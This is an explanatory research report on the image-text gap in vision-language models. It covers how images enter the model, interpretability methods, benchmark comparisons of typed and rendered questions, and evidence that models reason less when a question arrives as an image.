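# Why vision-language models treat the same task differently as an image and as text

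## How images and text enter the same model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. A user can type a question or send a picture of it, and the model may treat the two differently. It may answer the typed question correctly and the pictured one wrongly, write out its reasoning for one but not the other, or refuse one and comply with the other. Explaining these differences requires following an image from its pixels to the model's answer, which a small addition problem can illustrate.

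In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave models two-digit calculations such as "56 + 14" in two versions. In the text version, the prompt contains the typed calculation and a request for the result as a single number. In the image version, the calculation appears in large black type at the centre of a white image of 75 × 338 pixels, and only the request is text. Two versions of a task with the same content form a matched pair.

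### From characters and pixels to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and represents each one as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied split numbers into single digits, so the typed sum 56 + 14 becomes the tokens 5, 6, +, 1 and 4, possibly with extra tokens for the spaces. The model looks up each token's vector in a fixed table, so every 5 starts out as the same vector.

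Pixels have no such table, so the drawn sum first goes to a vision encoder, a network that turns patches of an image into vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the encoder in Google's Gemma 3, which cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 × 16. An adapter, here a single linear projection, then converts each of the 256 resulting vectors to the length the language model expects. These vectors, called visual tokens, go into the input beside the vectors for the typed request.

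Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL accepts images at their original resolution. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also uses 14-pixel patches, but its adapter, a small two-layer network, merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one visual token. Each token therefore covers 28 × 28 pixels, and the image of the sum becomes about three rows of twelve tokens.

The text version has about five tokens and the image version has 36 or 256, and they do not match one to one. A digit can straddle two patches, many patches are entirely white, and no label marks which visual token belongs to the 5. But visual tokens pass through a deep network before they reach the language model. In a typical encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other, so a visual token over the 5 may already carry information about the 6 beside it, while the typed 5 enters the language model without any information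 about its neighbor.

### Through the layers of the backbone

From here both versions pass through the same network, the language backbone, which is a stack of layers (34 of them in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3). Each token has its own position in the sequence, and at each position a vector runs up through the stack while every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. A layer adds to it twice. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions, and then its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of many simple units called neurons, transforms what each position holds without drawing on any other. Leaving out some rescaling, the update for token *i* is

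$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{attention}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i).$$

The attention term stops at *i*, and that is why a later token can read an earlier one but not the reverse. A head computes a query vector *q* for the token that reads and a key vector *k* for each token it might read from. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, in the notation of *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), is

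$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \begin{cases} q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *d* is a fixed scaling constant, the vector length. Since exp(−∞) is zero, everything after token *i* gets no weight at all. Language models have this causal mask because they learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, and a token with access to its successor would make the exercise trivial. In the typed sum the 4 can draw on everything to its left. No information about the 14 ever reaches the 5.

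An image usually comes before the question about it, so its visual tokens pass through every layer without any information about the question. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) trace the routes that the attention mask permits, from the image to the question and from both to the words of the answer. The vectors for the image and question stay fixed once the model begins to write. An attention head in layer 10 reads the representations that earlier tokens have on entering that layer. If the visual tokens come to hold something useful only at layer 25, the question tokens can pick it up only in the remaining layers. One proposed explanation for models' difficulty with images depends on this delay, as does back-patching, which copies a token's representation from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the model again.

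The causal mask is an odd fit for image patches because a picture has no order in time, so some designers remove it. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) let image tokens attend to one another in both directions but kept the mask for text. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) notes that Google's PaliGemma goes further by letting every input token, whether from the image or the prompt, attend to every other, which gives the visual tokens access to the question.

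At the last position of the prompt, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. If the calculation is correct, "7" gets the highest score. The model appends it to the prompt and runs again to produce "0". Nikankin and colleagues divide the prompt into data positions (the sum, typed or drawn), query positions (the request) and the generation position (the last token). Within a matched pair of prompts, essentially only the data positions differ.

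### Adapted, native and cross-attention models

An adapted model, such as Alibaba's recent Qwen3-VL, uses an adapter to connect a vision encoder to an already trained language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first training stage that updates only the adapter, on about 67 billion tokens, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. The next stage trains all parts together on roughly a trillion tokens. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model, so image content enters at more than one point.

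A native model trains on images and text together from early on. The backbone of an adapted model had already learned to process text before images were added, which is an obvious possible cause of differences in how the model handles the two. If native models also show a difference, adding images late cannot be the whole cause.

A natively multimodal model can still have a vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a natively multimodal family in which most sizes have a frozen encoder. Only the 12-billion-parameter version has none. It replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single 35-million-parameter matrix multiplication, applied to raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels. Qwen3.5, which *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video, also has an encoder. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata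 and Nakashima (2026) sort models by what the backbone receives, and add a further family, which includes Meta's Chameleon, that turns an image into discrete codes in the same stream as the text.

Papers use the labels "native" and "adapter" differently. Shukor and colleagues reserve "native" for models trained from scratch with no pretrained parts. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL as native because image features enter a joint backbone. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) classifies Qwen2.5-VL as adapter-based and Gemma 3 as native. Nikankin and colleagues classify Gemma 3's architecture as "adapter", though they note that its backbone was trained on images from the start. This report classifies models by the training history of the backbone.

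The third design, cross-attention, keeps images out of the token sequence. The backbone processes only text, and additional layers let the text positions attend directly to the image encoder's output. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how DeepMind's Flamingo did this with a language model whose own parameters stayed mostly fixed. *CASA* (2025) contrasts cross-attention with token insertion, which needs no change to the backbone's architecture. Because no visual tokens pass through the backbone in the basic cross-attention design, experiments that track or swap those tokens layer by layer do not apply to it.

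| Models | How the image enters | Backbone trained on text alone first? | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Pixtral-12B, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL | encoder, adapter, visual tokens | yes | adapted |
| Gemma 3, Qwen3.5, most sizes of Gemma 4 | encoder, adapter, visual tokens | no | native |
| Gemma 4 12B | patches projected straight into visual tokens | no | native |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | encoder, read through added layers | yes | cross-attention |

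### Three kinds of matched pair

The drawn sum is rendered text, which means written words or symbols turned into an image. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) pair the text of whole exam questions with images of the same questions, in black type on a white canvas of 1280 × 720 pixels. This is the cleanest comparison because both versions contain exactly the same symbols. If the model behaves differently on the two, the cause lies in how it reads the pixels or in what it does after reading them.

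A scene and its description match less closely. In one task, Nikankin and colleagues show the model a computer-generated picture of four coloured objects and ask for the colour of the third from the left; the text version lists the four colours in order. In another, the model counts the trees in a picture, or in the sequence "book tree book cup cup ball tree". In the text version, the objects are already separated and named, and shapes, shadows and distances are left out. A model that does worse on the picture may have failed at a step that the text version doesn't require.

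Some tasks ask for a fact about an entity that is either pictured or named. For example, the model receives a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier, or its name, and has to supply the country. Neither version contains the answer, so the model must recall it from training. With the photograph, the model must also recognize the glacier, so Venhoff and colleagues first ask it what the picture shows and discard the cases it gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues remove photographs that give the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

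Applying a result from one kind of pair to another requires further evidence. For example, *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces a word in a question with a natural picture of what it names in one condition, and with an image of the written word in another. Both conditions send the content through the vision encoder, but only the first requires the model to recognise an object.

### Two meanings of "modality gap"

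Many papers on these questions use the term "modality gap", but with different meanings. Sun and colleagues and *TokenSwap* use it for a difference in behaviour, chiefly accuracy, between the image and text versions of a task. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, mean that image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of a shared space. That usage comes from models such as CLIP, which match pictures to captions and don't write answers. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) defines the gap as the squared distance between the average image vector and the average text vector, $\lVert \bar{x} - \bar{t} \rVert^2$. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, use the term for all of geometric separation, late processing of images and a bias towards text, and blame the gap for poor performance on visual tasks.

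In what follows, *image-text gap* means the difference in a model's behaviour between the two versions of a matched pair, and *representation distance* means how far apart the model's internal vectors for those versions lie. Whether the distance causes the gap is an open question that needs experiments, and treating the two as the same thing would make the answer true by definition. The average positions of images and text can also coincide when the individual pairs do not. Suppose that on a single axis the picture of a cat lies at +1 and the picture of a dog at −1, while the word "cat" lies at −1 and "dog" at +1. Both averages are zero, so the distance between the averages is zero, but each picture is at the same point as the wrong word.

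### What probing, ablation and patching can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations, the vectors inside it. For example, researchers could train a probe to recover the first digit of the drawn sum from the visual tokens at layer 10. Success would show that the digit is present there in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Failure would not prove the digit absent, since a linear classifier might miss the form it is in. Ogata and Nakashima therefore run two experiments. In the first, they use a probe to test whether what a picture shows can be read from the visual tokens at each layer. In the second, they add noise to those tokens at one layer and check whether the answer to "is this alive?" changes.

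Ablation, like adding noise, is an intervention. Researchers silence a component, or fix it at an average value, to see what depends on it. If the model stops answering 70 when one attention head is silenced, something in the calculation relied on that head, but the head may have carried a digit, the plus sign, or merely the fact that the prompt is arithmetic. If the answer doesn't change, the head may still have been involved, because backup heads sometimes take over when the usual one fails (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Researchers can also ablate a direction in activation space, such as the refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ.

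Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, is more selective. For example, the answers to "56 + 14" and "56 + 34" begin with different digits, 7 and 9. An experimenter can save one head's output while the model runs the second sum, then substitute it for that head's output on the first. If the score for 9 rises relative to the score for 7, the head carries something that depends on the tens digit of the second number. The experiment cannot detect components that respond to the plus sign, because it is the same in both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same kind of comparison with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which detects components that handle the landmark but not those that handle the grammar.

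Copying activations from an intact run into an altered one tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while copying from the altered run into the intact one tests whether the model needs the activations that were replaced. These tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one helps, but disturbing one breaks nothing. If the job requires both heads, disturbing either one causes failure, and restoring only one has no effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against overstating what a successful patch shows. A patch that changes the output identifies one sufficient way to change the behaviour, which may be neither necessary nor the only one, and the finding holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Swaps between the image and text versions of a matched pair are harder still, because no single visual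 token corresponds to the typed 5, so the experimenter has to choose where to put the activation.

Patching needs a fresh run for every component, and a large model has far too many for that. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients, the slopes that say how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. If *M* is the score of interest, *a* the original activation and δ the change that a patch would make, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect and its estimate as

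$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant along δ. Kramár and colleagues (2024) show in *AtP* that attention often violates this assumption. When only one key varies, a head's attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Suppose a patch would lower *s* from 7 to −3. The weight starts at 0.999, where the curve is almost flat, and would fall by about 0.95. The slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.009, so the method misses a very important component. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change. They propose screening every component with the fast estimate, flagging the doubtful ones and correcting only those. Nikankin and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the slope over five points between the two inputs.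 They then use these scores to select the components of a circuit, a small set that is enough to carry out a task.

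## The size of the gap, and the part played by fonts, resolution and misreading

Nearly every VLM tested does worse when a question is given as an image instead of text. This image-text gap ranges from a fraction of a point to more than 60 points, depending on the model and on how researchers render the images. Models do misread images, mostly when the text is small or handwritten, but misreading cannot account for the largest gaps, because the models with those gaps can transcribe the same images and then answer correctly from their own transcripts.

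### Typed and rendered questions

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested about 30 models on 1,500 questions, giving each question once as typed text and once as an image of that text. Five hundred come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and have no picture. The other 1,000 refer to a picture, which the model receives in both versions, so only the question changes form.

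Every model scored lower on the rendered questions. The drops ranged from 0.3 points for Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B-RL to 31.0 for NEO-9B-SFT, which fell from 59.5% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Increasing a model's size does little to reduce the drop. The 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 lost 10.9 points, and the 241-billion-parameter version lost 13.7.

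Across 18 of the models, the average gap was 15.2 points on the questions without a picture and 10.5 on those with one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a picture helps the model recover from a misread word. The difference may also come from the questions themselves, since the two groups contain different questions from different exams. The gap also varies a lot among questions with a picture. Ovis2.5-9B, for instance, lost 1.0 point on questions about what the picture shows and 15.7 on questions that require expert knowledge.

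### Words replaced by pictures

*TokenSwap* keeps most of each question as text and replaces only certain words with pictures of what they name. It has 1,516 such questions, built from MMLU, with 6,946 pictures, or between four and five per question on average. It includes a question only if an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered the typed version correctly, failed when the chosen words were removed, and succeeded again when captions of the pictures were put in their place.

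All 42 models lost accuracy, by 19.6 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash lost the least (4.2 points) and InternVL2-8B the most (47.4). In a subset of nine models, the average gap was about 13.5 points when one word was replaced and around 20 when more were.

A picture takes up many more tokens than the word it replaces, so the longer input might itself lower accuracy. To check this, the researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score for all nine models, and the number of blank images made almost no difference.

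They then replaced each word with an image of the written word, so the model had no object to recognise. Scores fell by only 0.4 to 7.0 points for seven of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.4% on text, 97.6% with images of words and 92.6% with pictures, so most of its loss came from working out what the pictures stood for. Two weaker models behaved quite differently. LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 71.0% on text to 31.5% with images of words, and was only slightly lower with pictures, at 30.1%.

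Some of the loss may come from pictures that are hard to identify. Two people tried to name 213 of them from four options and got 92.0% and 89.2% right. If errors at that rate were spread evenly, a third or more of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person misnames. The size of the gap also depends on the model used as a filter. When the researchers rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-5-mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, although the ranking of the nine models they retested stayed the same.

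A model's gap on one kind of matched pair may be a poor predictor of its gap on another. Eight models were tested on both *TokenSwap* and SEAM, a benchmark that pairs text and images in chess, chemistry, music and graph theory. Across those eight, accuracy on the two benchmarks correlates strongly (0.81 for text and 0.91 for images), but the gaps are almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

### Equal accuracy, different answers

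Accuracy alone can understate how differently a model treats the two versions. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, once as text and once as an image.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 70 | 50 |
| Right only as text | 0 | 20 |
| Right only as an image | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong in both versions | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy on text | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy on images | 70% | 70% |
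| Questions where the form decides the result | 0 | 40 |

Each model is as accurate on images as on text. But model B gets 40 of the 100 questions right in one form and wrong in the other.

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, therefore measured agreement question by question. Their benchmark, REST, presents each question as text, as an image, and in a mixed form that is part image and part text. The questions come from MMLU, from a school science test called ARC, and from a set of arithmetic word problems. The researchers also wrote new systems of linear equations that no model could have met in training. To keep reading easy, they left out long questions and those with typeset formulas, and drew the rest in black on white at high resolution.

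They score consistency as the share of the *N* questions on which the model gives the same answer in all three forms:

$$\mathrm{RER} = \frac{|\{q : f(q_{\text{text}}) = f(q_{\text{image}}) = f(q_{\text{mixed}})\}|}{N}.$$

They add a second measure because the first counts two identical wrong answers as agreement. They take the questions that the model gets right in at least one form and calculate the share it gets wrong in another. With only two forms, model A would score 0 and model B 40/90, or 44%.

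None of the 15 models was fully consistent. The rate of identical answers ran from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Of the questions GPT-5-mini could solve, it got 8.7% wrong in at least one form. These figures cover only questions whose images the model had transcribed without a wrong letter or digit. Including the misread questions lowers no model's consistency by more than 1.6 points, so misreading explains very little of the disagreement when the images are clean.

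Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a real case of model B. On the new equations it scored 48.0% with text and 48.7% with images, but it gave the same answer in all three forms only 24.7% of the time. It therefore solved at most 24.7% of the equations in every form, which means that it failed at least about half of those it solved as text when they appeared in another form. The images probably don't cause all of this disagreement, since a model near the limit of its ability may also change its answer when a typed question is reworded. Only a comparison with reworded text could show how much the images cause.

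The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it favours text. On the public benchmarks, most models did better with text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 79.4% on the typed arithmetic problems and 50.5% on the rendered ones. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models inherently do better with text. But on the new equations, six of the 15 models did better with images, so familiarity with the typed versions of public tests may explain part of text's advantage.

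### Fonts, resolution and real pages

To test how much the appearance of the text matters, Sun and colleagues rendered questions from four benchmarks in inverted colours, in a monospaced font and in a handwriting font, and compared each version with their default of plain black type. Changing the style shifted a model's accuracy on a benchmark by up to 38 percentage points. Of 60 comparisons, 38 were statistically significant, but only handwriting lowered accuracy on average. Most models kept their accuracy at half the resolution but lost it quickly below that. InternVL3.5-8B, which has a component that adapts to resolution, was unaffected.

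van Sprang and colleagues got a different result for fonts. In an extension called REST+, they drew each of 1,085 MMLU questions in ten ways, combining three fonts with three resolutions and adding one version in coloured type. For most models, accuracy differed by less than 2 points between fonts, even with a cursive one. Colour mattered more, and most models did better with red or yellow text than with black. Resolution mattered most where it affected reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the questions correctly at 200 dots per inch and 57.4% at 50, and its consistency fell from 76.3% to 53.6%.

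Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement about fonts to measurement, because they measured accuracy and REST measured consistency. A font can indeed affect consistency without changing accuracy. If it spoils ten answers and corrects ten others, accuracy stays the same, but the set of answers that agree with the text version changes. But a 38-point loss of accuracy would almost certainly affect consistency too, unless the model already got the lost questions wrong as text. The REST+ result for fonts also concerns accuracy.

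Differences in the set-up offer a better explanation. REST+ uses multiple-choice questions and prompts the model to reason step by step in every version. Sun and colleagues included free-form arithmetic and programming, and their prompts specify only the format of the final answer, so the model can reason first or answer at once. If the look of an image influences that choice, fonts would matter a great deal in their tests and hardly at all in REST+. No experiment has tested this by running the same fonts under both kinds of prompt. The handwriting fonts also differ, and some are harder to read. In *VISTA-Bench*, ordinary fonts gave similar results, while a brush script lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMLU score from 68.5% to 64.5%.

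The set-up matters just as much when researchers compare whole benchmarks. Both Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used MMLU questions in plain type, and they had four models in common:

| Model | MMLU questions in VISTA-Bench, text → image | MMLU in Sun and colleagues, text → image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2% → 70.2% | 92.3% → 90.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.2% → 57.6% | 83.0% → 80.7% |
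| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% → 58.2% | 78.4% → 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.0% → 62.4% | 67.8% → 67.4% |

GPT-5.2 has a gap of 13 points in one study and 1.4 in the other. The studies also report different scores on typed text, so their results may differ because of the choice of questions, the prompt or the settings as much as the images. The measured gap depends on how the model is tested as well as on the model itself.

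The gap reversed in one case, when Sun and colleagues asked models questions about entire scientific papers, given either as text or as images of the PDF pages. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text and 77.3% with the page images, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 30.5% and 64.4%. The researchers suggest that real pages resemble the documents these models trained on, while black type on a white canvas does not.

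The look of the pages seems to explain only part of the gain. In their control experiments, they drew the text of the papers as plain images, and three of four models still did much better than with typed text. On the full set of questions, GPT-5.2 scored 55.4% with text, 71.6% with plain images and 75.2% with the real pages, so the look of the pages accounts for less than 4 points of a gain of almost 20. With Wikipedia articles, some models did better on plain images than on screenshots. InternVL3.5-8B scored 91% on plain images and 84% on screenshots, although the wording of the screenshots sometimes differs from the typed passage. Very long typed inputs seem to hurt these models, and the experiments don't show why.

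### Whether the models can read the images

Sun and colleagues added two tests to separate reading the image from the steps that follow. In the one-pass test, they give the model a typed prompt to transcribe the image and then solve the problem in the same response. In the two-pass test, the model only transcribes the image, and the researchers then give it the transcript as a new typed question, without the image. If the model then answers correctly, its transcript must have contained the information it needed.

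The table below lists the results for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. In the second column, the problem and the instruction are both in the image. In the third, only the problem is in the image, and the instruction is given as text.

| Model | Text | Image only | Image and typed instruction | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 56.9% | 94.8% |
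| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 4.9% | 75.9% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 77.9% | 68.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B loses 63 points when the problem is given as an image but recovers all of them when it works from its own transcript, so it can read the problems. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solves almost every problem when the instruction is drawn into the image and almost none when the instruction is typed beside it, although the drawn problem is the same. Pixtral-12B scores very poorly even with typed text, but reaches 75.9% when it has to write out the problem before solving it. These differences suggest a change in how the models answer rather than in what they can read, and Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to much shorter responses.

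On other questions, misreading may still explain some of the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.4% on typed MMLU questions, 71.0% on images and 73.6% with two passes, so its own transcripts recovered only about a third of the loss. Transcription errors could explain the rest, but the two-pass test can also fail for other reasons. GPT-5.2 solves 96.5% of the arithmetic problems directly from the image and only 68.2% in two passes, so the procedure itself must lower accuracy. Models sometimes follow an instruction in the image instead of transcribing it. A failure to recover the loss in two passes is therefore weak evidence of misreading, although a recovery is good evidence that the model can read the image.

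Liu and colleagues ran a similar test, using separate text-recognition programs to transcribe the rendered questions and giving the models the output as text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.0% with transcripts from the best program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, compared with 52.3% from the image and 59.1% from the original text. The corresponding scores for InternVL3.5-8B were 56.9%, 50.2% and 59.3%. They conclude from the remaining shortfall of 2 to 3 points that the gap goes beyond recognition errors, but this doesn't follow. The model receives text in both cases, and a perfect transcript would be identical to the original question, so the shortfall must come from mistakes or lost formatting in the transcript. The gain over the image scores is also ambiguous, because giving the model a transcript removes both its own misreadings and every other effect of receiving the question as an image.

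Sun and colleagues also tested whether poor transcription goes with low accuracy. For each combination of model and dataset, they calculated the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the original) of the transcript from the two-pass test. They then correlated this rate with accuracy. The correlation was 0.163, which is weak and positive. If misreading were the main problem, it should be clearly negative.

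This figure is weaker evidence than it might seem. The accuracy it uses comes from the two-pass test, where the model answers from text, so it doesn't directly measure how well the model answers from an image. The calculation also mixes easy datasets with hard ones and strong models with weak ones, which could hide a real effect. And an error rate doesn't reflect which words are wrong. Misreading 14 as 74 in a fifty-word problem is an error of only 2%, but it makes the answer wrong.

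Sun and colleagues checked for misreading more directly. They had Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B transcribe 50 handwritten questions from each of three datasets, then tested whether a model's transcription errors on a question correlated with whether it had answered that question correctly from the image. The models got between 0.9% and 6.1% of the words wrong, and the correlation was not significant for either model on any dataset.

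With 50 questions, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the check would miss a moderate effect. In five of the six combinations, the model also scored higher on the handwritten sample than on the whole benchmark in the default font, so there was little loss from handwriting to explain. The exception was InternVL3-8B on ARC, which scored 68% on the sample and 90% in the default font. It misread only 2.2% of the words there, which supports the view that something other than legibility lowered its score.

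All these tests show only that a model can read an image when asked to transcribe it. The model may extract less from the same image when answering a question about it.

### Which parts of a model read text in images

Research on models' internals gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) hid a number or a sentence in pages of rendered text and asked models to copy it. They looked for the attention heads that attended most strongly to the image patches containing it as the model wrote the answer. When they switched off the top 20 of these heads in Qwen2-VL-7B, its score on questions about scanned documents fell from 76.3 to 59.7. Switching off 20 random heads left it at about 75. On typed questions, switching off the top 20 heads lowered the score only from 58.0 to 56.8.

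The heads that copy from typed text partly overlap with those that copy from images. Switching off 20 of the typed-text heads cut the score on typed questions to 36.4 and the score on documents to 67.1. So the two kinds of reading share some components, but reading from an image also relies on some that reading typed text hardly needs.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, selected heads by their output instead. They put a random word on a photograph, asked the model to transcribe it, and measured how strongly each head's output favoured that word. In four models, transcription failed completely when they fixed the top 10% of heads at their average output. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads from late layers did less damage. The top heads can also produce words for parts of an image that contain no text. When the researchers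 forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers".

The heads attend to different parts of the image depending on the question. In one example they attended to a subtitle when prompted for the text, and to a cartoon mouse when prompted about the animal. Feucht and colleagues could also decode words from the visual tokens at the first layer of the language backbone. The content of a written word can therefore be present from the start but missing from the answer if later heads do not retrieve it.

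Researchers disagree on where in the layers this happens. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, took photographs containing signs and labels, and made copies with the writing painted out. The difference between the activations for each pair shows what changes when text is present. They found the few directions *p* that capture most of this difference and removed them from the residual stream *h* at one layer at a time:

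$$h \leftarrow h - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h \cdot p_i)\, p_i.$$

If text reading depends on those directions at that layer, accuracy on questions about the signs should fall. The largest fall in Qwen3-VL-4B, 70 points, came at layer 18 of 36. In Phi-4 it came a quarter of the way up, and in InternVL3.5-4B at layer 2. Steinberg and Gal link the difference to where the models add image features, which is at several layers in Qwen3-VL and only at the input in the other two. But the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B was most sensitive at layer 26, near the top, and with other kinds of text the most sensitive layer in Qwen3-VL-4B was 30 or 4. The early intervention in InternVL3.5 also affected much more than text reading, cutting accuracy on spatial questions from 69% to 25%. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) cites other work that places text reading in a block of two or three layers, deeper than any other visual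 function.

These interventions show that certain heads and directions are necessary for reading text in images. None of them compares matched pairs, so they do not show that failures in these components cause the image-text gap. In the experiment that came closest to testing this, Baek and colleagues redistributed the attention of the reading heads to make them work better, and scores on scanned documents rose by less than one point.

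### Where the gap has nearly closed

For rendered text in a clean font, several models now have almost no gap in accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points in *VISTA-Bench*, and Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each lost less than one point in the written-word control of *TokenSwap*. MiMo-VL-7B had the smallest gap in *VISTA-Bench* after reinforcement learning, but the gap narrowed because its text score fell from 64.5% to 61.9%, while its image score fell less, from 62.2% to 61.6%.

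Models still find natural pictures harder than pictures of text. With natural pictures, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.7 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6.2 and GPT-5.2 lost 8.5. In *TokenSwap*, models trained to reason at length had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the other models. Asking the other models to reason step by step did not reliably narrow their gap.

The evidence for models from late 2026 is less direct. *CueClash* (2026) tests how well models judge three-dimensional relations between objects in a picture. Claude Opus 5.5 got 88.0% right when given the image and a written definition of each relation, and 95.5% when given ground coordinates as text and no image. The comparison isn't matched, because the coordinates provide positions that the model must infer from the image. With both the image and the coordinates, the model scored 95.7%, so adding the image to the coordinates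 did no harm.

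## Shorter reasoning when the question is an image

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 63 points lower on arithmetic problems when they are given as images, even though it can read them. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to missing reasoning steps. The model writes out the steps before answering a typed problem, but usually writes only the answer when the problem is an image. This explanation fits Qwen3-VL-8B's arithmetic results well, but fits other models and other kinds of question less well. An image-text gap also appears in later experiments even when a model writes no reasoning in either version.

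### Response lengths

On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B's responses average 617 characters when the problem is given as text and 32 when it is given as an image. Pixtral-12B's average 115 and 22. In one problem, a hiker on a 12-mile trail walks four miles in the first hour and two in the next, and the task is to find how fast she must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour. Given the text, Qwen3-VL-8B writes 593 characters, working out that the whole trail should take three hours, that one hour and six miles remain, and that she must walk at 6 miles per hour. Given the image, it writes only "12" inside answer tags, 19 characters in total.

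Written steps help because once a result such as "3 hours" is in the response, the model can read it and use it in the next step. A model that answers at once has to do the whole calculation inside its layers.

Response length does not track accuracy in every model, though. InternVL3-8B averages 131 words per GSM8K response from text and 142 from images, but it solves only a little over half as many problems from images. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it averages 4.8 words from text and 122.3 from images, while its accuracy falls from 59.8% to 33.9%. Sun and colleagues note that it often transcribes the MMLU image before answering, so a long response doesn't necessarily contain reasoning.

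The MMLU lengths are also hard to interpret because, in the example prompts, only the typed version tells the model to respond with just the letter of the correct answer. The GSM8K prompts have the same wording in both versions, so arithmetic is the fairer comparison.

### Coding the errors

If models skip their working, they should make more of the mistakes that writing it out prevents. To test this, Sun and colleagues first built a list of error types. GPT-5.2 described what went wrong in 1,000 sampled responses, which produced 415 provisional labels. The model then compared new errors with the existing labels, while a person reviewed every proposed change, until 50 errors in a row needed no new label. A human expert grouped the labels into categories. The researchers then classified up to 150 errors for each combination of model and benchmark, 5,245 in all.

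Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors from text and 16.7% of those from images, and the share of format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of conceptual or factual errors and of faulty reasoning hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that image input leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppresses the working that would catch slips.

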